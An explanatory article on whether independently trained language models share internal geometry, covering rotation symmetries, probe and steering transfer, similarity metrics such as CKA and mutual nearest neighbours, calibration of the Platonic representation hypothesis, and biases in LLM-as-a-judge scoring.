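# Whether language models share an internal geometry, and what happens when one model judges another

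## What it means for two models to share a geometry

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. The model first turns each input token into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors in sequence, mixing in information from earlier tokens, and the model computes the probabilities from the last layer's vector. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation. An activation often has several thousand numbers, so it is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, called that layer's activation space.

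Training, rather than an engineer, determines what each of those axes stands for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two broad stages. In pre-training, developers run the model on billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of its connections, whenever the model makes mistakes. This produces a base model. In post-training, developers refine the base model with chosen examples to imitate, with rewards for outputs that people prefer, or with rewards for answers that pass a check, as in mathematics and code. The chatbots that most people use have been through both stages.

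Much of the research below concerns "independently trained" models, meaning models with different architectures, training procedures and data pipelines. They are seldom trained on different data. According to *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), most large language models draw on overlapping collections of web text, including Wikipedia.

### Directions and curves

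The latent geometry of a model is the set of distances, angles, directions and neighbourhoods among its activations. Researchers care about it because it seems to reflect meaning. In the classic example, the vector from "king" to "queen" is nearly the same as the vector from "man" to "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces this example to word vectors from 2013. If the pattern holds in general, a concept such as gender is a direction in the space.

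A direction can be used as a probe, to detect a property in an activation, or as a steering vector, to change the model's behaviour. Probing takes the dot product of the direction and the activation, and a high score indicates that the property is present. Steering adds the direction to the activation before the remaining layers run. One simple way to make a steering vector is to take the average activation for texts that have the property and subtract the average for texts that lack it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found that in each of three models, the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment was not the best one for changing it.

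Models also represent some features as curves or surfaces, called manifolds. Lee and colleagues distinguish the weak hypothesis that some features are directions from the strong hypothesis that all of them are, and they list counterexamples to the strong one. Activations for the days of the week lie around a circle, and those for numbers in addition problems lie along a spiral. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that in Mistral Large 2, the activations for stars and constellations lie on a sphere, in positions that match their places in the night sky. It may be better to measure distance along a manifold than in a straight line. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, distances along the curve for sequential concepts tracked differences in the model's output probabilities better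 than straight-line distances did.

### Four claims under one name

Two people can draw maps of the same town, one with north at the top and the other turned so that the high street runs along the bottom edge. Whether the maps agree depends on how they will be used, and the same is true of two language models. At least four different claims are called "shared geometry".

Two models **share coordinates** if a vector copied from one represents the same thing in the other, just as two maps share coordinates if the station is in square D4 on both. Models almost never do. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) tested small models that had each learned a single language. When a sentence's activation was copied unchanged from one model to another, the closest activation in the second model belonged to the sentence's translation 0.2% of the time. Many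 pairs of models don't allow such copying at all, because their activations have different numbers of dimensions.

Two models share a geometry if one model's map fits the other's after being rotated and, if necessary, reflected. Zhou and colleagues fitted one rotation (reflections allowed) between each pair of models on some sentences and tested it on others. The rotation raised the success rate from 0.2% to 88.7%, because the models' maps already had much the same shape but used different axes.

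Calling two geometries the "same shape" means nothing if too much turning and stretching is allowed. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that a claim of sameness is incomplete until it names the changes that count as redescription. The paper distinguishes three sets of permitted changes, each wider than the last.

| Permitted change | Distances | Angles and order of neighbours | Which points lie on a line |
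|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, reflection, shift | kept | kept | kept |
| The same, plus uniform enlargement | changed | kept | kept |
| Any reversible linear map, plus shift | changed | changed | kept |

The bottom row lets the film stretch in one direction and not in another, which is so permissive that with only three landmarks, any triangle can be fitted onto any other. Similarly for models, Yao and colleagues cite a result that when activations have at least as many numbers as there are test inputs, a similarity score that ignores all reversible linear maps generally cannot distinguish any two models. How much it means for two models to be "the same up to a linear map" therefore depends on how many inputs were tested and whether the map works on inputs that weren't used to fit it.

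**Shared neighbourhoods.** On both maps, the bakery is next to the post office and the quarry is far from everything. This claim is only about which items are near each other. The usual test lists an item's *k* closest items in each model and counts the overlap. If six of the ten words nearest to "elephant" are the same in both models, the score for that word is 0.6. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used a score of this kind in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* to support their conjecture that models converge on one shared picture of reality as they improve.

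**Shared use.** Two models share a geometry in this sense if an activation from the first, moved to the matching point in the second, leads the second model's later layers to produce the output the first would have produced. Testing this requires an intervention. Zhou and colleagues ran an English model on a prompt about one country, rotated the resulting activations, and inserted them into another model at the point where its own prompt named a different country. In 66% to 85% of cases, depending on the language, the capital of the inserted country became more probable. The rate was 76% to 98% for activations taken from the receiving model itself, about half for random vectors, and less than half for unrotated copies. This was a weak test, since any rise in probability counted as a success, but the gap between rotated and unrotated activations is hard to explain unless the receiving model's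 later layers could use the rotated ones.

### Which claim implies which

If two models give the same inputs the same coordinates, their representations also have the same shape, since they match without any rotation or scaling. If "same shape" means that one set of representations can be rotated and uniformly scaled to match the other, then models with the same shape also share neighbourhoods. Rotation preserves distances and uniform scaling multiplies them all by the same factor, so each input's neighbours stay in the same order from nearest to farthest.

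A linear transformation can change which points are nearest neighbours if it stretches one direction more than another. Suppose the bakery on a town map is one unit east of the school and the church is two units north of it. The bakery is the school's nearest neighbour. Tripling all east–west distances moves the bakery three units away, so the church becomes the nearest neighbour.

Two models can agree on which points are neighbours even when no linear map aligns them. Suppose three houses along a road are drawn at positions 0, 1 and 3 on one map and at 0, 1 and 10 on another. Each house keeps its nearest and second-nearest neighbour, but no rotation, enlargement or other linear map turns one drawing into the other. A high neighbourhood score is therefore weaker evidence than a successful rotation. With real models every match is approximate, so even a close rotation may not preserve neighbours,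 because an error that is small compared with the width of the town can still be large compared with the gap between two adjacent houses.

What about use? It is tempting to think that if two models arrange everything alike, they must be doing the same thing with it. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved otherwise for the simplest case, a network with two layers and no non-linear steps. It computes

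output = W₂ W₁ × input,

and its internal activation is W₁ × input. Choose any reversible matrix Q, replace W₁ with QW₁, and replace W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The two Qs cancel, so the output is the same for every input, while the internal activations may have stretched and sheared out of recognition. To make the point, Braun and colleagues built a network that solved its task perfectly with its internal points arranged in the outline of an elephant. One can also leave W₁ alone and change W₂. Then the internal geometry is identical, down to the coordinates, and the outputs differ.

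So shared use does not require shared neighbourhoods (Q carries activations from one network to the other without loss), and even shared coordinates do not guarantee shared use. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to small non-linear networks. It gives examples of networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated geometries, and of networks that compute different functions but have highly correlated ones.

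These proofs show that this can happen in networks far smaller than a language model, but not that it is common. Braun and colleagues also proved that the freedom shrinks for networks whose output has to withstand small random changes to the weights, and Theiss and colleagues found that a preference for small weights can restore a single geometry that does reflect the computation. The geometry of large trained models may well reflect their computation too, but this has to be tested empirically, and a similarity score alone is not a sufficient test.

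Similar activations contain the same information if the similarity is strong enough. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that if two representations match in their ability to reconstruct the input, they also match on any task that depends only on the input. But this result concerns the information that some decoder could extract, and a model's later layers may not use all of it. Landau and Keren (2026) make the corresponding philosophical point in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, arguing that what an internal state represents depends partly on the components that use it.

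There is some evidence of this gap in full-sized models. Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes and steering vectors between three assistants from different families, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the receiving model's own above-chance accuracy. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the transferred steering vectors kept less of their effect than the probes did. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by thresholds set in advance, so this is only a tendency. It is consistent with the theory, which allows two models to be more alike in how a concept can be read from them than in the effects that concept has.

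### When one model judges another

Developers now routinely ask one model to score or label the text of another. The practice spread because a judge model needs only the text and some instructions, whereas older automatic measures also needed a reference answer. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) describes early results in which strong models agreed with human preferences at a high rate but also favoured longer answers and answers in certain positions.

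When a judge labels another model's text, the label may describe the judge as well as the text. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two judges with expert ratings of 320 summaries, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judges scored between 0.48 and 0.64 on coherence, consistency and relevance, but −0.42 and −0.11 on fluency, which is worse than chance. Part of the reason may be that the instructions called for text without formatting problems, while every summary was in lower case. If so, the judges gave low marks because the lower-case text conflicted with the instructions, and the marks had little to do with how well the sentences read.

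The judge effect is how far a score moves when the text stays the same and the judge changes. A small effect is only limited reassurance, because two judges can share a fault. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a valid judge's verdict should stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the quality being judged and change when a minimal edit does. The paper also reports that simple predictors given only the surface form of the answers could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. Agreement with such labels is therefore weak evidence that a judge has measured the intended quality. Researchers have also documented self-preference, in which a judge scores its own outputs above equally good ones from elsewhere.

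A model that judges another normally receives only text, not the other model's activations. A difference in how the two models lay out their activations therefore doesn't by itself imply that one will misjudge the other. The orientation of either layout, for example, makes no difference to the score.

Murphy and Brostow (2026) note in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that you can apply any reversible change of coordinates to a layer's activations and undo it in the layers that follow without changing the network's function. A judge model altered this way returns the same verdict on every text, so its bias is unchanged. Mismatched coordinates therefore cannot, on their own, bias a judge's labels.

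A judge's geometry could still affect its labels, regardless of the subject model's geometry. For example, post-training might push confident answers and correct answers close together in the judge's activation space, and its later layers might then give them similar scores. To show that this happens, one would have to change the judge's training, keep the texts fixed, and find that the change in its geometry accounts for the change in its scores.

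## Why separately trained models end up with different coordinates

Training adjusts a model's weights to predict text well. A vast number of weight settings make exactly the same predictions and differ only in the coordinates of the model's internal activations, so training does little to favour one set of axes over another. Two training runs that start from different random weights will almost never end on the same setting.

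### The same function in other coordinates

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it to the stream. A layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. In both parts, the first weight matrices read from the stream and the last one writes to it. Outside the layers, one matrix writes the stream's first value, and another reads its final value to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary.

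Braun and colleagues changed the coordinates inside a two-matrix network with an invertible matrix Q and its inverse Q⁻¹, and the same trick works on a whole transformer. Replace each writing matrix W with QW and each reading matrix W with WQ⁻¹. Where the stream used to hold h, it now holds Qh. A reading matrix computes

WQ⁻¹ × Qh = Wh,

exactly as before. The layer's update u comes out as Qu, and Qh + Qu is Q(h + u), which is the old sum in the new coordinates. The same thing happens at every layer, and the final matrix cancels the last Q, so every output probability stays the same.

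Normalisation complicates this, because the model usually rescales the vector to a standard size before a layer reads the stream. Suppose it makes every vector one unit long, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Let Q double the first coordinate. The stream then holds (6, 4), which normalisation turns into about (0.83, 0.55), and Q⁻¹ turns that into (0.42, 0.55). The direction is right, but the vector is only 69% as long as it should be. For the activation (0, 5), there is no error. Because the error varies from one activation to the next, no fixed change to the weights can correct it.

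Rotations and reflections avoid the problem because they preserve all lengths. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved that any rotation or reflection of the stream leaves the outputs of such a transformer unchanged. They then rotated the activations of existing models so that most of the variation fell on some of the axes, and deleted the other axes. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLaMA-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on tasks it was given without examples.

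Some designs allow fewer rotations. LayerNorm, an older kind of normalisation, also subtracts the vector's average from each of its numbers, which singles out the direction in which all the numbers are equal. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that rotating before this step gives the same result as rotating after it only if the rotation keeps or reverses that direction. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this restriction by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices. Normalisation also usually multiplies each axis by its own learned factor. If the normalisation comes just before a layer, the next matrix can absorb these factors, but if it comes at the end of a layer, a general rotation changes the function.

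The restriction is even tighter inside the feed-forward part, because each hidden neuron applies a non-linear function to a single number. One common choice replaces negative numbers with zero, so (1, −1) becomes (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 90 degrees first gives (1, 1), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). But renumbering the neurons doesn't change the layer's output, as long as the matrices on either side are reordered to match. For a layer with 2,048 hidden neurons, the number of possible orders has about 5,900 digits.

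*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) list these freedoms, and the table shows the main ones. An attention head is one of several parallel units in the attention part. It compares "query" and "key" vectors to set how much weight each earlier token gets.

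| Part of the model | Change that preserves the function | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | normalisation removes overall size but reacts to uneven stretching |
| Feed-forward neurons | reordering | the non-linear step acts on each number separately |
| Attention heads | reordering | the layer adds up their outputs |
| Queries and keys within a head | any invertible matrix, undone on the other side | only their dot products matter, though some ways of encoding word position narrow the choice |

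### How chance picks one solution

Developers usually draw the starting weights at random from a distribution that favours no direction. If you rotated the starting point, plain gradient descent would follow the same path, rotated. Every orientation is therefore equally likely, and the random draw settles which one a run ends up with. (Models that share their starting weights are a separate case.)

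Theus and colleagues provide evidence on whether real models differ mainly in their coordinates. They trained two small language models from scratch on the same collection of books and tried to average their weights. Averaging normally produces a model that predicts badly, because weights in the same position do different jobs in the two models. The researchers measured the damage as the rise in prediction error along the line between the two sets of weights. The rise was 4.35 with no alignment, 1.58 after they searched for the best reordering of one model's parts, and 0.41 when the search could also rotate the residual stream. The same procedure brought it to zero for small image models.

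Li and Shen, who adjust both models instead of one, brought the rise close to zero for language models with 160 million parameters and kept it small for models with billions. The permitted adjustments don't change what either model computes, so much of the apparent distance between the two sets of weights must have been a difference in coordinates. The remaining 0.41 could be a real difference between the models or a failure to find the best rotation.

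### A probe that fails when copied

In a simple example, models A and B both have two-dimensional activations. Model B represents the same three concepts as model A, but rotated anticlockwise by 90 degrees, so (x, y) in A becomes (−y, x) in B. In model A, the direction (1, 0) is a probe for "animal", and a positive score means animal.

| Concept | Activation in A | Activation in B | Probe in A | Same probe copied to B | Rotated probe in B |
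|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| dog | (2, 2) | (−2, 2) | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| car | (−1, −3) | (3, −1) | −1 | 3 | −1 |

Every distance between concepts is the same in both models. Cat and dog are 1.41 apart, and cat and car are 5.66 apart. The copied probe still gets all three concepts wrong because model B has the same information along a different direction. Rotating the probe by 90 degrees too gives (0, 1) and restores the original scores exactly, because a dot product doesn't change when both vectors rotate together.

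Someone who didn't know the rotation could work it out from "cat" alone, which is at 18 degrees in A and 108 degrees in B. They would need a second concept if the map might also include a reflection. Real activation spaces need far more matched examples. They also have thousands of dimensions, so two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and a copied probe tends to give noise instead of reversed answers.

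*Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) compared two public collections of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, on about 20,000 words that appear in both. The average cosine similarity between a word's two vectors was 0.01, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The researchers then replaced each vector with a list of its cosine similarities to 300 randomly chosen anchor words, which stays the same if the whole collection is rotated. The average similarity between a word's two lists was 0.86, and a word's closest match in the other collection was now usually the word itself. The geometries still matched only partly, since a word's ten nearest neighbours in the two collections overlapped by roughly half.

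### Five trainings of one autoencoder

The two word collections came from different methods and different texts, which could explain some of the mismatch. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, largely avoids this problem by training the same autoencoder five separate times on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a vector and then reconstructs the input from that vector.

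To plot these vectors, Maiorca used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points spreads out most. When he fitted it separately to each of the five spaces, the clusters for the ten digits had almost the same arrangement in every plot. When he applied the directions from the first space to the other four, their plots no longer showed that arrangement. Each direction is a list of numbers relative to the first network's axes, and the same numbers give a different direction in another network.

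This evidence comes from inspecting plots by eye, for a small network and easy images, and a two-dimensional plot can hide disagreement in the dimensions it drops. Moschella and colleagues had already avoided dropping dimensions by using an autoencoder that compressed each digit to two numbers, so they could plot the whole space. The plots from different training runs were close to rotated or reflected copies of each other.

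### Axes that are not quite arbitrary

Plain gradient descent has no preferred axes, but developers mostly train language models with Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's update according to that weight's past gradients. Rotating the weights changes this scaling, so Adam follows a different path. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that some random rotations of the weights make Adam train worse.

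Adam also has visible effects on particular axes. Transformers tend to develop a few outlier dimensions, whose values are far larger than the rest. *BERT Busters* (2021) found them in six models of the BERT family, an early line of transformers. Disabling them altered less than 0.0001% of the weights but badly hurt performance. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) changed the optimiser so that it kept its running averages in a rotated set of axes, and the outliers almost disappeared. This is good evidence that Adam and similar optimisers are a cause, because an outlier dimension depends on the choice of axes. After a rotation, the same vector is just as long but no longer lies along a single axis.

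Two models' own axes match each other only slightly better than randomly rotated axes do. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) used 627 sentences to compare twelve models from six families with a small reference model. They paired each axis of one model with the axis of the other that correlated with it most strongly, then checked the correlation on sentences they had held back. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The models' own axes did better in all twelve pairs, so the difference is real, but the best rotation the researchers could find did far better than either.

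The researchers also tracked the gap during training in pairs of models that differed in random initialisation and data order. It was close to zero before training and grew mostly late in training, which fits an effect of the optimiser better than one of the architecture. They suggest Adam as one possible source but did not test it.

Even a large gap would not mean that the models share coordinates. The method searches for the best partner for each axis, so axis 5 in one model may pair with axis 912 in another, and a probe copied number by number from one to the other would still fail.

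Models of different widths can still share a geometry, even though coordinates can't be copied from one to the other. Theus and colleagues point out that one can embed a narrow model's residual stream in a wider one, preserving lengths and angles, without changing the function the model computes.

### What equal outputs guarantee

The symmetry argument lists ways in which two models can differ and still compute the same thing, but it does not show that the list is complete. For the last layer, *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves a theorem that comes close to showing this. The theorem covers a broad class of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3.

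Write f(x) for the last activation the model computes from a text x, and g(y) for the vector that the model stores for token y. The probability of y coming next is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Take two tokens, a and b, and divide one probability by the other. The constant of proportionality cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

log p(a | x) − log p(b | x) = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)).

Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities for every text. The left side is then the same for both models, so the right sides are equal too. If the activations have M numbers, choose M pairs of tokens and put their difference vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix L for the first model and L′ for the second. The M equations become

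L′ᵀ f′(x) = Lᵀ f(x), and so f′(x) = T f(x), where T = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ.

T does not depend on x, so the same matrix maps every last-layer activation of the first model to the matching activation of the second. The proof requires the difference vectors to point in M independent directions, so that both matrices are invertible. This is usually easy to satisfy because a model has many more tokens than numbers per activation. The smallest version of GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and 768 numbers per activation.

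The theorem's linear map T need not be a rotation. It may stretch some directions more than others, so distances and neighbours can differ between two models with identical outputs. The theorem also covers only the last layer. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were closer to a linear match than three earlier ones. This agrees with the theorem but doesn't really test it, because the four models do not have equal outputs.

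Separately trained models do not share the same internal coordinates. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models' output probabilities can be arbitrarily close even when no linear map relates their activations. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and is closely related to the quantity that training reduces.

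In a made-up example, two models are given a photo of a cat, and both give "cat" a probability of 0.9998. The first gives "dog" 0.00019 and "truck" 0.00001, and the second swaps those two values. The divergence between the models is only about 0.0005. But the proof above uses differences of log probabilities, and the difference between "dog" and "truck" is +2.9 in the first model and −2.9 in the second. Unlikely answers therefore help determine the geometry as much as likely ones do, even though they barely affect the divergence.

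Nielsen and colleagues built their pairs of models on the same principle. Each input's activation points towards the vector for its correct label, and the second model has its labels arranged in a different order. Lengthening the label vectors makes both models more confident, so their outputs become more alike, without changing their activations. As the length increased from 3 to 18, the divergence between the models' outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average correlation between their activations under the best linear match never rose above 0.001.

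The researchers found something similar in networks they simply trained. Two runs of an image classifier reached test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but trucks lay between cars and ships in one run and between cars and horses in the other. This example is weaker than the theorem because the two runs' outputs were not nearly equal, with a divergence of about 1.1, despite their similar losses. The classifier also had to fit ten classes into two dimensions, far fewer than a language model has.

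Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models must have similar activations if they are nearly equal on a stricter measure of closeness, based on how log probabilities vary. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks came closer to each other on this measure and had more similar activations. But the guarantee holds only when models are very close, and the image classifiers were too far apart for it to apply.

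### Layers before the last

Two networks can produce identical outputs and still have different geometry in their earlier layers, as Braun and colleagues' elephant showed. A simple way to get the same freedom in a non-linear network is to add neurons to a hidden layer and set their outgoing weights to zero. The new neurons can respond to the input in any way, so they can completely rearrange the layer's geometry without affecting later layers. The researchers repeated the elephant demonstration on a non-linear network that classified handwritten digits, and its classifications of the training images stayed the same.

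They also let the weights of a small linear network drift at random among settings that all compute the same function. A linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start soon stopped working, although the network's behaviour had not changed. The copied probe in the table above fails for the same reason, except that here the coordinates changed within a single network.

The five autoencoders looked surprisingly alike given this much freedom. One possible explanation is that, among the many solutions that give the right answers, training favours those that have small weights or tolerate changes to them, so separately trained networks end up resembling each other up to a rotation. For linear networks, Braun and colleagues proved that the resistance to weight changes mentioned earlier leaves only rotations and reflections free, while neither accuracy on new data nor resistance to noisy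 inputs narrows the choice to a geometry that reflects the task. Similarly, most of the altered versions of their digit classifiers did as well as the originals on new images, but lost accuracy faster when the researchers added noise to the weights. The preference for small weights that Theiss and colleagues studied may have a similar effect, and developers routinely train models with one.

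## How similarity between models is measured and how much of it is chance

Separately trained models use different axes, so a similarity score has to ignore the axes and compare how each model arranges the same items. Researchers mostly use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole arrangement, and mutual k-nearest neighbours, which compares only which items are close to each other. Models with nothing in common still score above zero by chance on both, and on CKA that chance score can be very high.

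### Two scores and a small example

Run the same n texts through two models and pick one layer from each. Put the first model's activations in a matrix X, with one row per text and one column per axis, and the second model's in a matrix Y. Then subtract each column's average from that column. The linear version of CKA is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. Each entry of XᵀY measures how strongly one axis of the first model varies together with one axis of the second. You can get the same number by writing out, for each model, a table of the dot products between every pair of texts, and then taking the cosine similarity of the two tables. Rotating a model's activations leaves its table unchanged, so it leaves CKA unchanged too.

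The neighbour score averages the overlap between the two models' neighbour lists over all items. If A(i) and B(i) are the two models' lists of the k items closest to item i, then

score = average over i of |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k.

Take two made-up models whose activations are single numbers.

| Word | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest word in A | Nearest word in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beagle | 0 | 0 | poodle | husky |
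| poodle | 1 | 3 | beagle | husky |
| husky | 3 | 1 | poodle | beagle |
| van | 20 | 20 | lorry | bus |
| lorry | 21 | 23 | van | bus |
| bus | 23 | 21 | lorry | van |

After subtracting the averages, XᵀY is 601.3, while XᵀX and YᵀY are both 609.3. CKA is therefore (601.3 / 609.3)², or 0.97, because the large gap between dogs and vehicles outweighs all other differences. With k = 1, the neighbour score is 0 because the nearest word differs between the models for all six words. With k = 2, it is 1 because each word's two nearest neighbours are the other members of its group. The same two models can look identical or completely different, depending on how fine a distinction the score measures.

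### The Platonic hypothesis

The current debate began when Huh and colleagues conjectured that models are converging on one representation of reality, even when they are trained on different kinds of input, such as text and images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive. They argued that few representations can serve many tasks, that larger models are more likely to find the best one, and that networks tend to find simple solutions.

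They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised case. Consider a model trained to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the best such model has activations f that satisfy

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If every event in the world had exactly one picture and exactly one description, these probabilities would be the same for pictures as for descriptions. A vision model and a language model would then have the same table of dot products, up to a constant. Real captions leave most of a picture out, and some sentences have no picture at all. Huh and colleagues' own example is "I believe in the freedom of speech".

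Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well across a range of visual tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did. They also compared language models with vision models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten nearest images in the vision model and the ten nearest captions in the language model, and counted how many of those captions belonged to those images. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher. But the best score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

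### Why bigger models look more alike

A rising similarity score is evidence of convergence only if the score expected by chance doesn't rise with it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two ways in which the chance score also rises.

One is width, the number of numbers in an activation. Suppose the two models' activations are random and completely unrelated, and that within each model the axes are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Let C = XᵀY / (n − 1), the table of covariances between the first model's axes and the second's. With infinitely many texts, every entry of C would be zero. With n texts, each entry misses zero by a little, and its expected square is 1/(n − 1). A model of width d_x and a model of width d_y give d_x × d_y entries, so

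expected ‖C‖² = d_x d_y / (n − 1).

Two unrelated models with 1,000 axes each, tested on 1,001 texts, therefore have an expected total of 1,000 rather than zero. CKA's denominator also grows with width, but not fast enough to cancel this. If both models have width d and their numbers follow a bell curve, the chance level of CKA is about d / (n + d), where n is the number of texts. For a width of 1,000, that is 0.09 with 10,000 texts, 0.5 with 1,000 texts and 0.83 with 200.

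Real activations are less spread out than this. A few directions often carry most of the variation, and the chance level then depends on the number of those directions rather than the full width. So the formula gives a rough upper guide, and the true chance level for a given pair of models has to come from the data.

Width also distorts the score when the models have something in common. Gröger and colleagues proved that, in a simple random model with a shared signal, CKA on a fixed number of items tends to 1 as the width grows, however weak the signal.

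The neighbour score works much better because its chance level does not depend on width. If two models are unrelated, each item on the first model's list has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being on the second model's list, so the expected score is also k/(n − 1). For Huh and colleagues' test, with k = 10 and n = 1,024 items, chance is just under 0.01, and their best score was about 16 times that.

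Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers often compute the score for every pair of layers and report the best. A model with 32 layers and one with 24 give 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores is higher than a typical one. In simulations with random activations, Gröger and colleagues found that the best CKA kept rising as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128. More capable models tend to be both wider and deeper, so both effects tend to raise their scores, which is also what the Platonic hypothesis predicts.

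### Calibrating against shuffled pairs

Gröger and colleagues' remedy is to measure chance directly, by breaking the link between the two models and computing the score again.

1. Compute the score you intend to report. If it is the best over all pairs of layers, search all the pairs.
2. Shuffle the items for one model, so that each caption goes with a random image. Use the same shuffle for all of that model's layers, and compute the score again, including the search for the best pair.
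3. Repeat this at least 200 times.
4. Sort the real score in among the shuffled ones and find the value τ that marks off the top 5%. With 200 shuffles, τ is the 191st of the 201 values.
5. If the real score s is no higher than τ, the calibrated score is zero. Otherwise it is (s − τ) / (1 − τ).

For example, a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. A perfect score remains 1.

Shuffling leaves each model's set of activations unchanged, including its width and dominant directions. The method therefore needs no formula for the chance level and works for any similarity score. It requires the items to be interchangeable, so if the data contain clusters of related items, the shuffle has to preserve those clusters.

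The researchers applied this to Huh and colleagues' image and caption test, with 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model. They calculated how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
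| Fit after the best rotation (Procrustes) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in the global scores shrinks a great deal, while the trend in the neighbour scores hardly changes. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on shared neighbourhoods rather than a shared global shape, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They also tried a version of CKA that responds only to the exact distances between very close items. Most pairs of models scored no better than chance on it, so the models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are.

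All 204 pairs remained significantly more similar than chance on both kinds of score, so "global convergence disappears" is easy to misread. The increase in similarity with capability mostly disappeared, although for linear CKA the correlation is still a moderate 0.45. The version with the built-in correction gives the clearest evidence. Its formula already accounts for width, so the fall from 0.65 to −0.01 probably comes from correcting for the search over layers.

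### How local is a neighbourhood?

Ten neighbours are about 1% of a collection of 1,024 items. In the example with dogs and vehicles, the models agreed perfectly at k = 2 because each group had only three members. A collection of 1,024 Wikipedia images has the same problem. If it contains only a dozen pictures of birds, any two models that can recognise a bird will agree on most of the ten nearest neighbours of each bird picture.

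*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the 1,024 original images and captions as queries but searching for their neighbours in larger and larger collections. For a standard vision model (DINOv2) and a 3-billion-parameter language model (OpenLLaMA), the score at k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. At k = 1 it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. In a large collection, the two models can pick different neighbours that are both good matches. For example, the vision model might find a car photographed from the same angle while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

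A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level for a collection of that size, so the two models are certainly related. Koepke and colleagues answer that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so 1% overlap is evidence of only a partial match. When they kept k at 1% of the items as the collection grew, the score stayed stable. They interpret the "local" agreement that survived calibration as agreement about coarse categories.

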